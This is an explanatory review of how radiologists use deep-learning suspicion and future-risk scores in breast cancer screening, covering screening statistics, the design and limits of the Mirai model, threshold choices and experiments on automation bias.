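# How clinicians use opaque risk predictions in breast cancer screening

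## Breast screening, its readers and the scores they receive

Breast cancer screening is the regular X-ray examination of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are small and easier to treat. The X-ray image is called a mammogram, and the clinician who interprets it, usually a radiologist, is called the reader. In England, 2.15 million women aged 45 and over had a screening mammogram in 2024/25, and the programme found 19,291 cancers, about 9 for every 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026).

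Over the past decade, developers have trained deep learning models to score mammograms, and screening programmes and clinics have begun to give the scores to readers. Some scores rate the suspicion that a cancer is present now, while others estimate the chance that one will appear in the coming years. The better models are accurate on average, but neither the clinician nor the developer can fully explain a particular woman's score. How clinicians use a score depends a good deal on who looks at the image, how often readers disagree, and how rarely any of them sees a cancer.

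### From the X-ray to the letter

BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, invites all women aged 50 to 69 for screening every two years. A radiographer takes two X-ray views of each breast. Two radiologists then read the images independently (double reading), and each gives each breast a score from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both radiologists give both breasts a 1, the screen is negative and the woman gets a letter, which should reach her within 30 days under the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*. If either gives a 2 or more, the two radiologists hold a consensus discussion to decide whether to call her back. A third joins them if they cannot agree.

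A recall is a request for a woman to come back for more tests. According to Public Health Wales' *Your results*, about four in every 100 women are recalled, and the visit may take most of a morning or afternoon. The tests may include more X-rays, an examination by a specialist, ultrasound and a needle biopsy, which removes a little tissue for laboratory testing. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. Some women are diagnosed with cancer after a negative screen but before their next scheduled one, and these cancers are called interval cancers.

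Radiologists disagreed about mammograms long before they had risk models. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years after a screen. Of the 3,024 cancers that screening found, 23% had a normal score from one of the two radiologists, so consensus discussion caught cancers that one reader had missed. Radiologists discussed about 50,000 screens in this way and dismissed 30,242 of them, and 117 of the dismissed women later had an interval cancer. The dismissed women's odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times those of women whom both readers had scored normal, though the cancer did not necessarily grow at the spot the radiologists had discussed.

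In the United States, one radiologist would normally have read her images alone, with no meeting afterwards. The images would probably have come from tomosynthesis, also called 3D mammography, in which the X-ray tube moves in an arc over the breast and a computer builds a stack of thin slices, so overlapping tissue hides less. The radiologist records an assessment on BI-RADS, the standard American scale. Category 1 is negative, 2 benign, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious and 5 highly suggestive of cancer. Category 0 means the woman needs more imaging, and most American recalls begin with this category.

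The radiologist also has to report breast density, the share of the breast that is glandular and fibrous tissue instead of fat. Dense tissue can hide tumours because both look white on a mammogram, and it also raises the risk of developing cancer. Density has four categories, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. *Important Information*, the US Food and Drug Administration's summary of the mammography rules, sets out what the plain-language letter to the patient must say about density. A woman with dense breasts is told that other imaging tests "may help find cancers" in some people, and that she should talk to her healthcare provider. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the letter is due within 30 days of the examination, or within seven days of the interpretation if the finding is suspicious.

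### What happens to 1,000 women

In the Norwegian figures, both readers score about 897 of every 1,000 women as normal. The other 103 go to consensus, where readers dismiss 62 and recall 41. Six of the 41 have cancer and 35 do not. About two more women have an interval cancer within two years, so about eight of the 1,000 have or develop the disease.

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalled, here six of eight, or 75% (76.8% before rounding). Some interval cancers grow after the screen, and no reader could have found those. When radiologists who knew the outcome reviewed the earlier mammograms, 20 to 25% of interval cancers were visible. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme did not recall, here 957 of 992, or 96.5%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here six of 41, or 15%.

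Most recalls are false alarms because cancer is rare. The readers wrongly recall only 3.5% of the 992 healthy women, but that is 35 women, compared with the six whose cancers they find. The readers could wrongly recall no more than six healthy women, while still finding six cancers, if half of all recalls were to be cancers.

American radiologists recall about twice as many women. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analysed 458,175 tomosynthesis screens from 2011 to 2018. Per 1,000 screens, radiologists recalled 83 women, about 14 had a biopsy, and about five of those biopsies found cancer. Extra imaging is enough to clear most of the other women recalled. The table compares these results with the Norwegian ones and those of a Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double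 reading*. Some of the percentages were calculated from the studies' counts.

| | Norway | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Martiniussen and colleagues | *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* | Onega and colleagues |
| Readers per screen | 2 | 2 | usually 1 |
| Recalled per 1,000 | 41 | 36 | 83 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
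| PPV of recall | 15.3% | 19.8% | 6.9% |
| Sensitivity | 76.8% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 97.1% | 92.2% |
| Follow-up for missed cancers | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |

The American sensitivity looks best partly because missed cancers are counted for only 12 months, whereas European programmes count interval cancers for another year. Recall rates also depend partly on local custom. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, double reading recalled only 2.3% of women and still found 6.4 cancers per 1,000.

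Individual readers see few cancers. The median Norwegian radiologist interprets 2,992 screens a year, which would include about 19 cancers at the programme's rate of one screen-detected cancer per 160 women. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that readers interpret between 3,500 and 11,000 screens a year. Some American readers see far fewer cancers. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) collected digital screens read by 271 radiologists from 2003 to 2009. In that collection, 136 of the radiologists had read no screens from women whose cancer was found within a year.

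Readers also get little feedback. A reader who dismisses a true warning will learn of the mistake, if at all, when an interval cancer appears months or years later. The yearly audit that the FDA requires covers each physician's recall rate, cancer detection rate and PPV, but not sensitivity. To calculate sensitivity, a facility would need to know about cancers diagnosed elsewhere, which generally requires a link to a cancer registry. Radiologists therefore have little personal experience to help them judge whether to follow a model.

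### Two kinds of score

A suspicion score rates how likely a mammogram is to show a cancer now. Detection software usually gives the score for a specific location. *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*, DenseBreast-info's guide for patients and clinicians, describes a score of the relative confidence that there is cancer at a given site.

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* gives one example of such a scale. It tested a detection model on 908 mammograms of women who had already had breast cancer, half of whom had a new cancer in the other breast. The median score was 23.5 with a new cancer and 0.3 without one. A cut-off of 10, which the researchers set beforehand, caught 60% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 6% of the other mammograms. A quarter of the cancers scored 2.3 or less. If the same rates held among 1,000 ordinary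 screening participants with six cancers, the model would flag about four women with cancer and 61 without. This is only an illustration, because survivors differ from ordinary participants, but it shows that when cancer is rare, false alarms can outnumber detected cancers for a model just as they can for a reader.

A reader can partly check a suspicion score by looking at the marked spot and comparing it with earlier mammograms. She can also recall the woman for ultrasound or a biopsy, which will usually show within weeks whether the woman has cancer. But if the score is low, or if the reader dismisses a high one, nobody takes a biopsy, and nobody learns whether the score was right until the next screen or until an interval cancer is diagnosed.

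A future-risk score estimates the chance that a woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer within a stated number of years. Mirai, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates five-year risk from a mammogram that may look entirely normal, with no spot to inspect or biopsy. Testing such scores requires following groups of women for years. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 1,000 women with a score of 2% will be diagnosed within the stated period. One woman's outcome does not show that the model was wrong, even if she scores 5% and stays healthy or scores 1% and develops cancer.

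Doctors had risk scores before deep learning. Those scores were just as slow to test, but doctors could see their inputs. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, the American research network behind the tomosynthesis benchmarks, calculates a five-year risk from age, race, ethnicity, family history, breast density and previous biopsies. A doctor who doubts the result can check each entry for errors. However, the score is poor at distinguishing women with cancer from other women. Onega and colleagues report a median of 1.4% across all tomosynthesis screens and 1.7% across those with a cancer. This small gap helps explain why developers looked for more information in the image itself.

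Deep learning models provide that information, but they are opaque. A model passes the brightness values of the image through many layers of arithmetic, and the result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed the model mammograms from women whose outcomes they know, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the scores fit the outcomes. Developers do not choose individual weights or write rules about spiky margins or clusters of calcium. They can print out every weight and still be unable to say which feature of a woman's image raised her score, because the calculation uses all the weights at once.

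Both kinds of score are opaque, but the opacity affects their users differently. A radiologist who argues for recall at a consensus discussion can describe an irregular mass, and a colleague can dispute the description. A mark with a high suspicion score comes without a description, but readers can look at the marked area and form their own. They can't do this with a future-risk score of 4%, because it doesn't give them anything to look for.

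### Where a score enters the work

A programme can bring in a score before reading, during it, after it, or once the result is already negative.

Before reading, the score is used for triage, to decide how many readers, if any, look at a mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 tomosynthesis screens from Norway. Under the study's proposal, a model would read first and a radiologist would read only the screens it rated highly. The editorial calls these "high-risk" scans, although the model is designed for detection. Writers on the subject often mix the terms for risk and detection. On past data, this approach would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found, or roughly one for every 6,000 women at the Norwegian rate. No reader could overrule the model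 for women below the cut-off, so the only human judgement in their cases would be the choice of cut-off. A milder version keeps one reader for low scores and two for high ones. New Italian recommendations lean towards this kind of selection. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* reports that, under them, not every screen should always need two radiologists.

When software is used during reading, it marks and scores the image while the radiologist is still forming an opinion. This arrangement is the easiest to fit into existing work, but it is also the one that leaves no way to know afterwards what the radiologist would have concluded alone. In its guidelines as of July 2026, the European Commission suggests double reading with AI support over double reading without it, and suggests against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader. It rates the certainty of the evidence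 for both suggestions as very low.

The score can trigger a second-look alert after the radiologist has read the mammogram. If the radiologist calls the mammogram normal but the model rates it highly suspicious, the software prompts the radiologist to reconsider. Yao and Chae's editorial also introduces a French study that used a model in much this way, as a safety net for mammograms that radiologists had classified as normal or benign. With this approach, the radiologist records an opinion before seeing the model's output, so it is possible to count how often the alert changes that opinion.

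The fourth point comes when everyone agrees that the mammogram is negative. A future-risk score can then help decide whether the woman should have extra imaging, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), or return earlier. Breast density is already used this way, though guidance on it is far from settled. The American letter raises the possibility of other tests, while the European Commission's guidelines suggest additional tomosynthesis for women with dense breasts and suggest against additional MRI. A doctor who orders an MRI based on a future-risk score has no finding on the mammogram to support the decision.

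Software that marks mammograms is older than deep learning, and its record was poor. The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998, Medicare raised its payments for it in 2002, and by 2012 radiologists were using it on 83% of the screens in the American registries that Lehman and colleagues studied. CAD marked far too much. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, it made 2.8 marks per case and marked 82% of the cases without cancer. Lehman and colleagues estimated that, even if its benefits were as large as the most optimistic view held, radiologists would have to discount 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer. They found no benefit in their 625,625 screens: sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and both groups had 4.1 cancers found per 1,000 women. Among the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD, sensitivity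 was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without, a subgroup result that Lehman and colleagues treat with caution. One possible reason is that readers assumed unmarked areas were safe, even though, as *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* notes, they had to interpret the images before seeing any marks and were not supposed to drop a finding because CAD had missed it. The same review cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Most of those rejections were surely right, but in University of Chicago research reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, radiologists also dismissed 70% of the correct marks. Many of the radiologists who now receive deep learning scores learned to read mammograms with CAD.

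## Studies of the models: how a mammogram becomes a score

Companies often keep the workings of their scoring software secret. Mirai, a model that predicts future breast cancer risk, is an exception because its developers published the design and code. Yala, Mikhael and colleagues trained it on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 women screened at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston (*Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*, 2021). Outsiders can trace each step the model takes from mammogram to score, and several research groups have studied what affects the scores.

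### From four images to five risks

Mirai requires the four standard images of a screening examination, which show each breast from above and at an angle from the side. It does not use earlier mammograms. A neural network called the encoder processes each image separately by sliding small grids of weights over it. The encoder's early layers tend to respond to edges and specks, and its later layers to larger patterns. It outputs a list of 512 numbers, called features, which have no individual names.

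A second network, a transformer, combines the four lists into one that describes the whole mammogram. Language models use transformers to relate the words of a text to each other. This one receives each list with a label for its view, and it can relate what appears in one view to what appears in the others. A radiologist does something similar when she compares the two breasts or looks for the same spot from a second angle.

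Mirai next takes account of the woman's age, family history, hormonal history and other traditional risk factors. Older risk calculators need these entries, but many hospitals don't collect them, so Yala and colleagues trained Mirai to estimate them from the mammogram and use its estimates wherever the real entries are missing. Supplying the real entries made no significant difference to the accuracy of the five-year score. The team also measured how strongly each input affected the score. The mammogram had about 30 times the effect of the most important clinical entry, which was whether the woman carried a BRCA mutation, so checking the entries for errors tests very little of what determines a Mirai score.

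The developers also had to stop the scores from depending on the X-ray machine. During training, they used a second network to predict the machine from Mirai's internal numbers, and adjusted Mirai's weights to make those predictions fail. Without this step, a test program could often identify the machine from the risk scores alone, though nobody could have noticed the problem by looking at one woman's score. With it, the program did no better than chance.

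The last step turns the description of the mammogram into five risks, for cancer within one, two, three, four and five years. Five separate models could contradict each other, for example by giving a woman a higher risk within two years than within five. Mirai avoids this with an additive-hazard layer, which starts from a baseline and adds an amount for each year that cannot be negative. Krasnova, Krylov and Sorokin (2026), in *Beyond AUC*, write out the calculation. In slightly simpler notation, the cumulative risk by year k is:

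Fₖ = σ(b + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ)

Here b is the baseline and h₁ to h₅ are the yearly increments. The model calculates each as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If the result for an increment is negative, the model replaces it with zero, an operation called ReLU. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The table shows the calculation for an invented woman with a baseline of −5.0.

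| Year | Weighted sum | Increment after ReLU | Running total | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −4.6 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4.1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0 | −4.1 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.6 | 2.7% |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0 | −3.6 | 2.7% |

For the first year, the total is −5.0 + 0.4 = −4.6. Since e to the power of 4.6 is about 99.5, the risk is 1/100.5, or 1.0%. The model adds the increments before applying the sigmoid, so their effect on the percentage depends on the baseline. The second-year increment of 0.5 raises this woman's risk from 1.0% to 1.6%. For a woman with the same increments but a baseline of −4.0, it would raise the risk from 2.7% to 4.3%, and her five-year risk would be 6.9%.

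The design prevents predicted risk from falling from one year to the next, but allows it to stay the same. Zeros like those in the table occur in the published version of Mirai. When Krasnova and colleagues ran it on 5,011 Swedish examinations, the increments for years three and five were zero in every one. They attribute this to the rarity of cancer. Only about 2.5% of training examinations had a cancer diagnosis within five years, so most corrections during training lower the scores. Increments below zero are set to zero, and once this happens to an increment for nearly all women, further training cannot raise it again.

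These flat years went largely unnoticed because the usual measure of accuracy, the AUC, does not detect them. The AUC is the chance that a woman who will be diagnosed within the period scores higher than a woman who will not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In Boston, Mirai reached a five-year AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a widely used calculator based on age, family history and hormonal factors. But the AUC only compares women with cancer to women without, so a model can do well on it without any information about when a cancer will appear. Krasnova and colleagues tested timing separately, using only cases that led to a diagnosis. Given two cancers from different years, Mirai put the earlier one first 57% of the time. *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms* (2025) also objects on theoretical grounds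 that additive-hazard models compute the yearly risks in parallel, without conditioning on the woman having stayed free of cancer until then. A clinician can use the height of a five-year curve to rank a woman among others, but its shape is weak evidence of when a cancer will appear.

### What the scores respond to

Researchers have had to find out by experiment which properties of a breast raise the score, much as they would with a biological system.

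One property is asymmetry between the breasts. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, tested Mirai on examinations in which one breast was the mirror image of the other. The scores were consistently low, even when the image showed a lesion that needed attention. The team then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, that uses only differences between the breasts. It keeps Mirai's encoder but drops the transformer. For each of the two views, it compares the features of the left and right breasts at matching places and finds the window, one twenty-fifth of the view, where they differ most. The score is the average of these two differences.

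On screening examinations from Emory University in Atlanta, AsymMirai had a five-year AUC of 0.66, against 0.71 for Mirai. The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so left-right differences of this kind account for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores. (The correlations are identical for years two and three, and again for years four and five, which is what one would expect if Mirai adds nothing in years three and five.)

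AsymMirai partly explains its own scores by marking the tissue that produced them with a red box. A radiologist can judge whether the box lies on a real difference or on an artefact. The box does not show why that difference should mean cancer, and a radiologist cannot use it to explain Mirai's score for the same woman. Donnelly and colleagues describe three women who stayed free of cancer although AsymMirai gave them moderate or high scores. The first woman's implant was missing from one of the images, the second woman's breast was badly positioned, and the third woman had benign calcium deposits. Mirai ranked the first woman low, at the 20th percentile, but put the other two at the 84th and 95th, with nothing in its output to warn a reader about them.

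Mirai's predictions depend heavily on calcifications, calcium deposits that show up as white specks on a mammogram and are common in healthy breasts. *Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features* (2025) compared the model's 512 features with findings on mammograms from Emory and identified 18 that respond to calcifications. Among women whose screen was negative, a model with only those 18 features predicted cancer within five years as well as the full Mirai did, with an AUC of 0.66 for both. A model with 18 features for masses reached only 0.57. Radiologists who reviewed the calcification features confirmed that Mirai uses benign calcifications. But two models with the same AUC can rate different women as high-risk, so a doctor cannot conclude that calcifications raised a particular patient's score.

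Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, looked for patterns that recur across many women. They cut 72,268 mammograms from NYU Langone Health in New York into small squares, ran the squares through Mirai's encoder and grouped those with similar features. For each mammogram they calculated what share of the breast belonged to each group, then fitted a regression to see which groups went with a higher five-year risk. Some of the high-risk groups contained dense tissue, some thread-like structures, and others scattered specks of calcium with no suspicious cluster. Breasts that radiologists had rated as denser had more squares from the high-risk groups.

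Other high-risk groups consisted mostly of metal clips, which doctors leave in the breast to mark the site of a biopsy, and markers stuck to the skin. A clip is a reasonable predictor, since women who have needed a biopsy have a higher risk on average. But a doctor who already knows about the biopsy learns nothing new from the clip, and could count the biopsy twice if she adjusts the score for the woman's history. She cannot tell from the pattern analysis whether a clip raised this woman's score. The analysis also leaves out Mirai's transformer and final layer, so it shows which patterns the encoder detects, but not how much each one adds to the final score.

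In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) come closer to explaining an individual score. They rebuilt Mirai and AsymMirai around a new encoder trained on mammograms together with radiologists' reports. The rebuilt systems can highlight sentences in a woman's report that correspond to the visual cues behind her score. These explanations don't apply to the original Mirai, and they are limited to what a radiologist has already written. In one of the hospitals that supplied training data, the average report was 32 words long.

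Suspicion scores are easier to study because detection models mark a place on the image. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, applied two detection models to about 129,000 Norwegian screening examinations and selected those in the top 5% of both models' scores. Two experienced radiologists reviewed 120 of these mammograms from women with no cancer over the following six years and 120 from women whose cancer was found at screening.

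The marked spots in women without cancer looked quite different from the cancers. In about 70% of these women, the spot was a calcification with no other finding, and it was never a spiculated mass (a lump with spikes radiating from it). Among the cancers, 25% were calcifications alone and 29% were spiculated masses. About three-quarters of the calcifications in women without cancer were amorphous, meaning small and hazy, whereas the most common type in the cancers was fine specks of varying shape.

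This can help a reader interpret a high score, but it does not settle whether a particular mark is a false alarm. The typical false alarm is a mark on hazy calcifications, but a quarter of the cancers with calcifications had the same hazy type. Earlier images seem to help more. With earlier mammograms for comparison, the radiologists rated 93% of the cancer-free examinations as normal; without them, they rated 58% as normal and nearly all the rest as probably benign. Both figures are probably inflated, since the radiologists knew that these women had no cancer, and the original readers had already scored every one of the mammograms as normal.

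### Cancers to come and cancers already present

A model trained to predict a diagnosis within five years can succeed partly by detecting tumours that are already present. In the Boston test set, 147 of the 588 examinations that counted as followed by cancer led to a diagnosis within six months. Yala and colleagues also compared Mirai with the radiologists' BI-RADS assessments. For cancers diagnosed within one year, the radiologists had a higher AUC than Mirai (0.92 against 0.84). Over five years, the radiologists' AUC fell to 0.62 and Mirai's to 0.76, so Mirai must respond to something beyond what the radiologists had reported.

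It is less clear how well Mirai predicts cancers that are not yet visible or suspected, but studies on Emory data give a rough idea. An early validation found a five-year AUC of 0.76, but it included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order when they already have a reason to look. Donnelly and colleagues removed those and got 0.71. *Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features* found 0.66 in women whose cancer appeared more than six months after the screen. The samples were not identical, but accuracy fell each time researchers excluded cancers that were probably visible or under suspicion.

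In the most direct test of whether future risk is quite separate from present signs, Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026) ran detection models and risk models on the same 20,187 Swedish examinations. Their paper, *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, included 217 examinations that had been negative and were followed by an interval cancer. A risk model should do much better than a detection model on these 217 if the two are separate, but the risk model Mirai and Transpara Detection, a commercial product that looks for suspicious spots, both had an AUC of 0.76. With cut-offs that wrongly flagged 10% of the women without cancer, Mirai caught 34% of the interval cancers and Transpara Detection 41%, compared with 20% for breast density alone.

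Transpara Risk, a research version of a risk model from the same company, performed best. It combines the detection score with density and a separate measure of breast texture, and it flagged 108 of the 217 interval cancers (50%). The detection model had also flagged 84 of these. Only the risk model flagged the other 24, about one in nine of all the interval cancers, and both models missed 104.

A Swiss study of different software had similar results. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists to review the last mammogram before each of 119 interval cancers. The radiologists saw something that needed investigation in 37 of them. ProFound AI, a commercial system that gives both a suspicion score and a two-year risk, put 49% of these 37 women in its high-risk category, compared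 with 15% of the other 82.

Over the first year or two, then, a future-risk score is largely a detection score. Results over longer periods are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on mammograms from women who had at least one more screening round before their diagnosis, up to seven years later, and Mirai (0.71) and Transpara Detection (0.70) were again about equal. Some of those cancers may have been growing slowly for years. The marks that trigger a detection model, such as benign calcifications, may also be signs of higher risk themselves. A score of 4% could have either cause, and the doctor's response should depend on which it is. If the score is high because a tumour is faintly visible, the right response is to look at the mammogram again and perhaps do an ultrasound now. If it is high because the tissue is of a kind that tends to develop cancer, there is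 nothing to find yet, and closer monitoring over several years makes more sense.

### From a number to a decision

Readers rarely act on a model's raw output. They see a category, a colour or a mark, based on thresholds that somebody set in advance. ProFound AI's suspicion score runs from 0 to 100 and expresses confidence relative to the company's training data, so a score of 27 does not mean a 27% chance of cancer. Its risk score is a probability, which the company divides into four groups: low (below 0.15% over two years), general, moderate and high (1.6% or more). Lunit INSIGHT MMG, one of the detection models in the Norwegian review, marks the image only if the score is at least 10%.

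Mirai's scores have no natural cut-off, so Yala and colleagues chose one by matching an existing rule. American guidelines offer extra screening to women with a lifetime risk above 20%. On the Boston data, the Tyrer-Cuzick version of that rule left out about 85% of the women who would not get cancer. Mirai leaves out the same share with a five-year risk cut-off of 3.0% when the clinical entries are available and 2.6% when they are not. At those cut-offs it identifies 41.5% and 39.7% of the future cancers, respectively, compared with 22.9% for the Tyrer-Cuzick rule. The invented woman in the table, at 2.7%, would count as high-risk under the 2.6% cut-off but not the 3.0% one.

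Other researchers choose cut-offs based on how many women a clinic could serve. Wang and colleagues set theirs so that about 10% of women would qualify for an MRI. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of Mexican women, also set its threshold at the top 10% of scores, which in that group meant a Mirai score above 2.9%. This keeps the workload predictable, but whether a woman counts as "high risk" then depends on how her score ranks among the women tested.

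A cut-off that works at one hospital can also work poorly at another. With the Boston cut-off of 2.6%, Mirai wrongly flagged about 15% of the women without cancer in Boston, 11.5% in Taiwan and 7% in Stockholm, and the share of future cancers it caught in Stockholm dropped to 26%. The drop was much larger for an earlier model from the same group, which used a cut-off of 3.4% and caught 33% of the future cancers in Boston but 0.6% in Stockholm. That model could still rank the Swedish women fairly well, but their scores were so low that a clinic using the cut-off without first checking it on its own patients would have flagged almost none of them.

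The choice of cut-off can matter more than the choice of model. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) reports on a University of California, Los Angeles study in which researchers applied a commercial detection system to 26,693 past mammograms. The system sorts examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk, so its results depend on whether "intermediate" counts as positive. Its recall rates are hypothetical because nobody acted on its output.

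| | Sensitivity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 7.2% |
| Model, only elevated counted as positive | 74.4% | 14.0% |
| Model, intermediate and elevated counted as positive | 94.0% | 41.8% |

If six of every 1,000 women have cancer, counting the intermediate group as positive would add 278 recalls per 1,000 women and find about one more cancer. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because the women they recalled had further tests and any cancer was likely to be found within the one-year follow-up, whereas nobody investigated the spots that only the model had flagged. Even so, no programme could recall 42% of its participants. The intermediate category therefore leaves the decision with the person reading the mammogram. In an example from the study, the system marked an asymmetry and rated the examination intermediate, while the radiologist called it negative.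 The woman had no cancer diagnosis within a year, so the model was wrong about her only if an intermediate rating counts as positive.

Radiologists can be expected to set different thresholds for acting on a score. *Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025), a comment that draws on psychology and statistics, lists the reasons. MammoScreen rates mammograms from 1 to 10, while other products use percentages, and a radiologist may meet several scales in one day. After a software update, a mammogram that would have scored 3 last year can score 2. One radiologist may think that a score of 2 on a five-point scale justifies a biopsy while her colleague waits for a 3, and either may change her mind as she gains experience. Most radiologists do not know how the scores are distributed among their own patients, so they cannot tell whether a 3 is common or rare. Colours are ambiguous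 too, since about 8% of men of European descent cannot reliably tell red from green.

Bernstein and colleagues propose showing two error rates next to each score, calculated from the clinic's own past cases. In their example, 98% of the women who score 0.2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1 have no cancer, and 0.24% of the women who score lower do have it. They hypothesize that radiologists who see these rates would agree more often and raise fewer false alarms, and they outline an experiment to test this. Seeing the rates would at least correct the impression that a flagged mammogram probably shows a cancer. But each rate is an average over everyone on the same side of the threshold. A woman who scores 0.2 and a woman who scores 0.9 would both belong to the group in which 2% have cancer, and that figure is probably too high for the first and far too low for the second.

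## Reading experiments: wrong advice and added explanations

When a model gives a radiologist wrong advice in the clinic, nobody knows at the time that it is wrong. Researchers who study over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong, therefore use old mammograms whose outcomes they know. Some invent the advice and include deliberate errors, while others collect cases in which a real model failed. Both methods let researchers count how often readers follow wrong advice, and test whether readers do so less often if they see a heatmap or a certainty level, or if they give their own opinion first.

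### Invented advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had in fact chosen every suggestion themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

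The wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience much less accurate. The three groups had worked for an average of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced group chose the right category 79.7% of the time, the middle group 81.3% and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. The least experienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

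Some of these mistakes matter more than others. A radiologist who moves from category 4 to category 5 would still order a biopsy, but moving from 4 to 2 would mean sending a woman with a suspicious lesion home without one. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there is no record of how the same radiologists would have done alone.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar online experiment with 92 radiologists, who also believed that the AI was real. Each radiologist rated both breasts in 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. Their largest rating errors occurred when the suggestions had the largest errors.

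The radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestion, and they did so for 84% of the mammograms. Their ratings were correct 65% of the time when they had looked at the suggestion and 61% of the time when they had not. This comparison is rough because they chose when to look, and many of their correct ratings without the suggestion were for breasts that were clearly normal or clearly abnormal.

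The radiologists also rejected much correct advice, as readers in real screening programmes do. The suggestions were right 73% of the time, so a radiologist who followed them all would have done better than the group's average of 64%. When radiologists departed from a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time. The same radiologists therefore relied on the system too much for some breasts and too little for others. Readings in which a radiologist looked at a wrong suggestion but still reached the right answer took 89 seconds, compared with an average of 79.

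Experience does not consistently protect readers from wrong advice. Rezazade Mehrizi's group found no significant difference in errors between radiologists who read many mammograms and those who read few. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, by contrast, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) with and without a model that sometimes gave false alarms. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the false-alarm scans unremarkable without the model but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the beginners did, but still gave the wrong category more than half the time.

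### What an error rate does to the average

Both experiments contained far more wrong advice than a good model would give. Their results can be adapted to other error rates with a weighted average. If a share e of the suggestions is wrong, and readers are right with probability c after correct advice and w after wrong advice, their overall accuracy is:

A = (1 − e) × c + e × w

The table applies this to the figures from Dratsch and colleagues.

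| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 78% | 80% |
| 10% | 74% | 76% | 79% |
| 20% | 68% | 70% | 75% |
| 30% (as in the experiment) | 62% | 64% | 71% |

At an error rate of 5%, even the beginners lose only three points, although they still follow most of the wrong suggestions. By the same formula, advice helps on average as long as the error rate e is below (c − u) / (c − w), where u is the probability that readers are right when they work alone. In the online experiment, c was 78%, w was 28% and u, taken from ratings made without the suggestion, was 61%. With those figures, a model could be wrong up to 34% of the time before its users would do better without it, though the 61% is an unreliable baseline for the reasons above.

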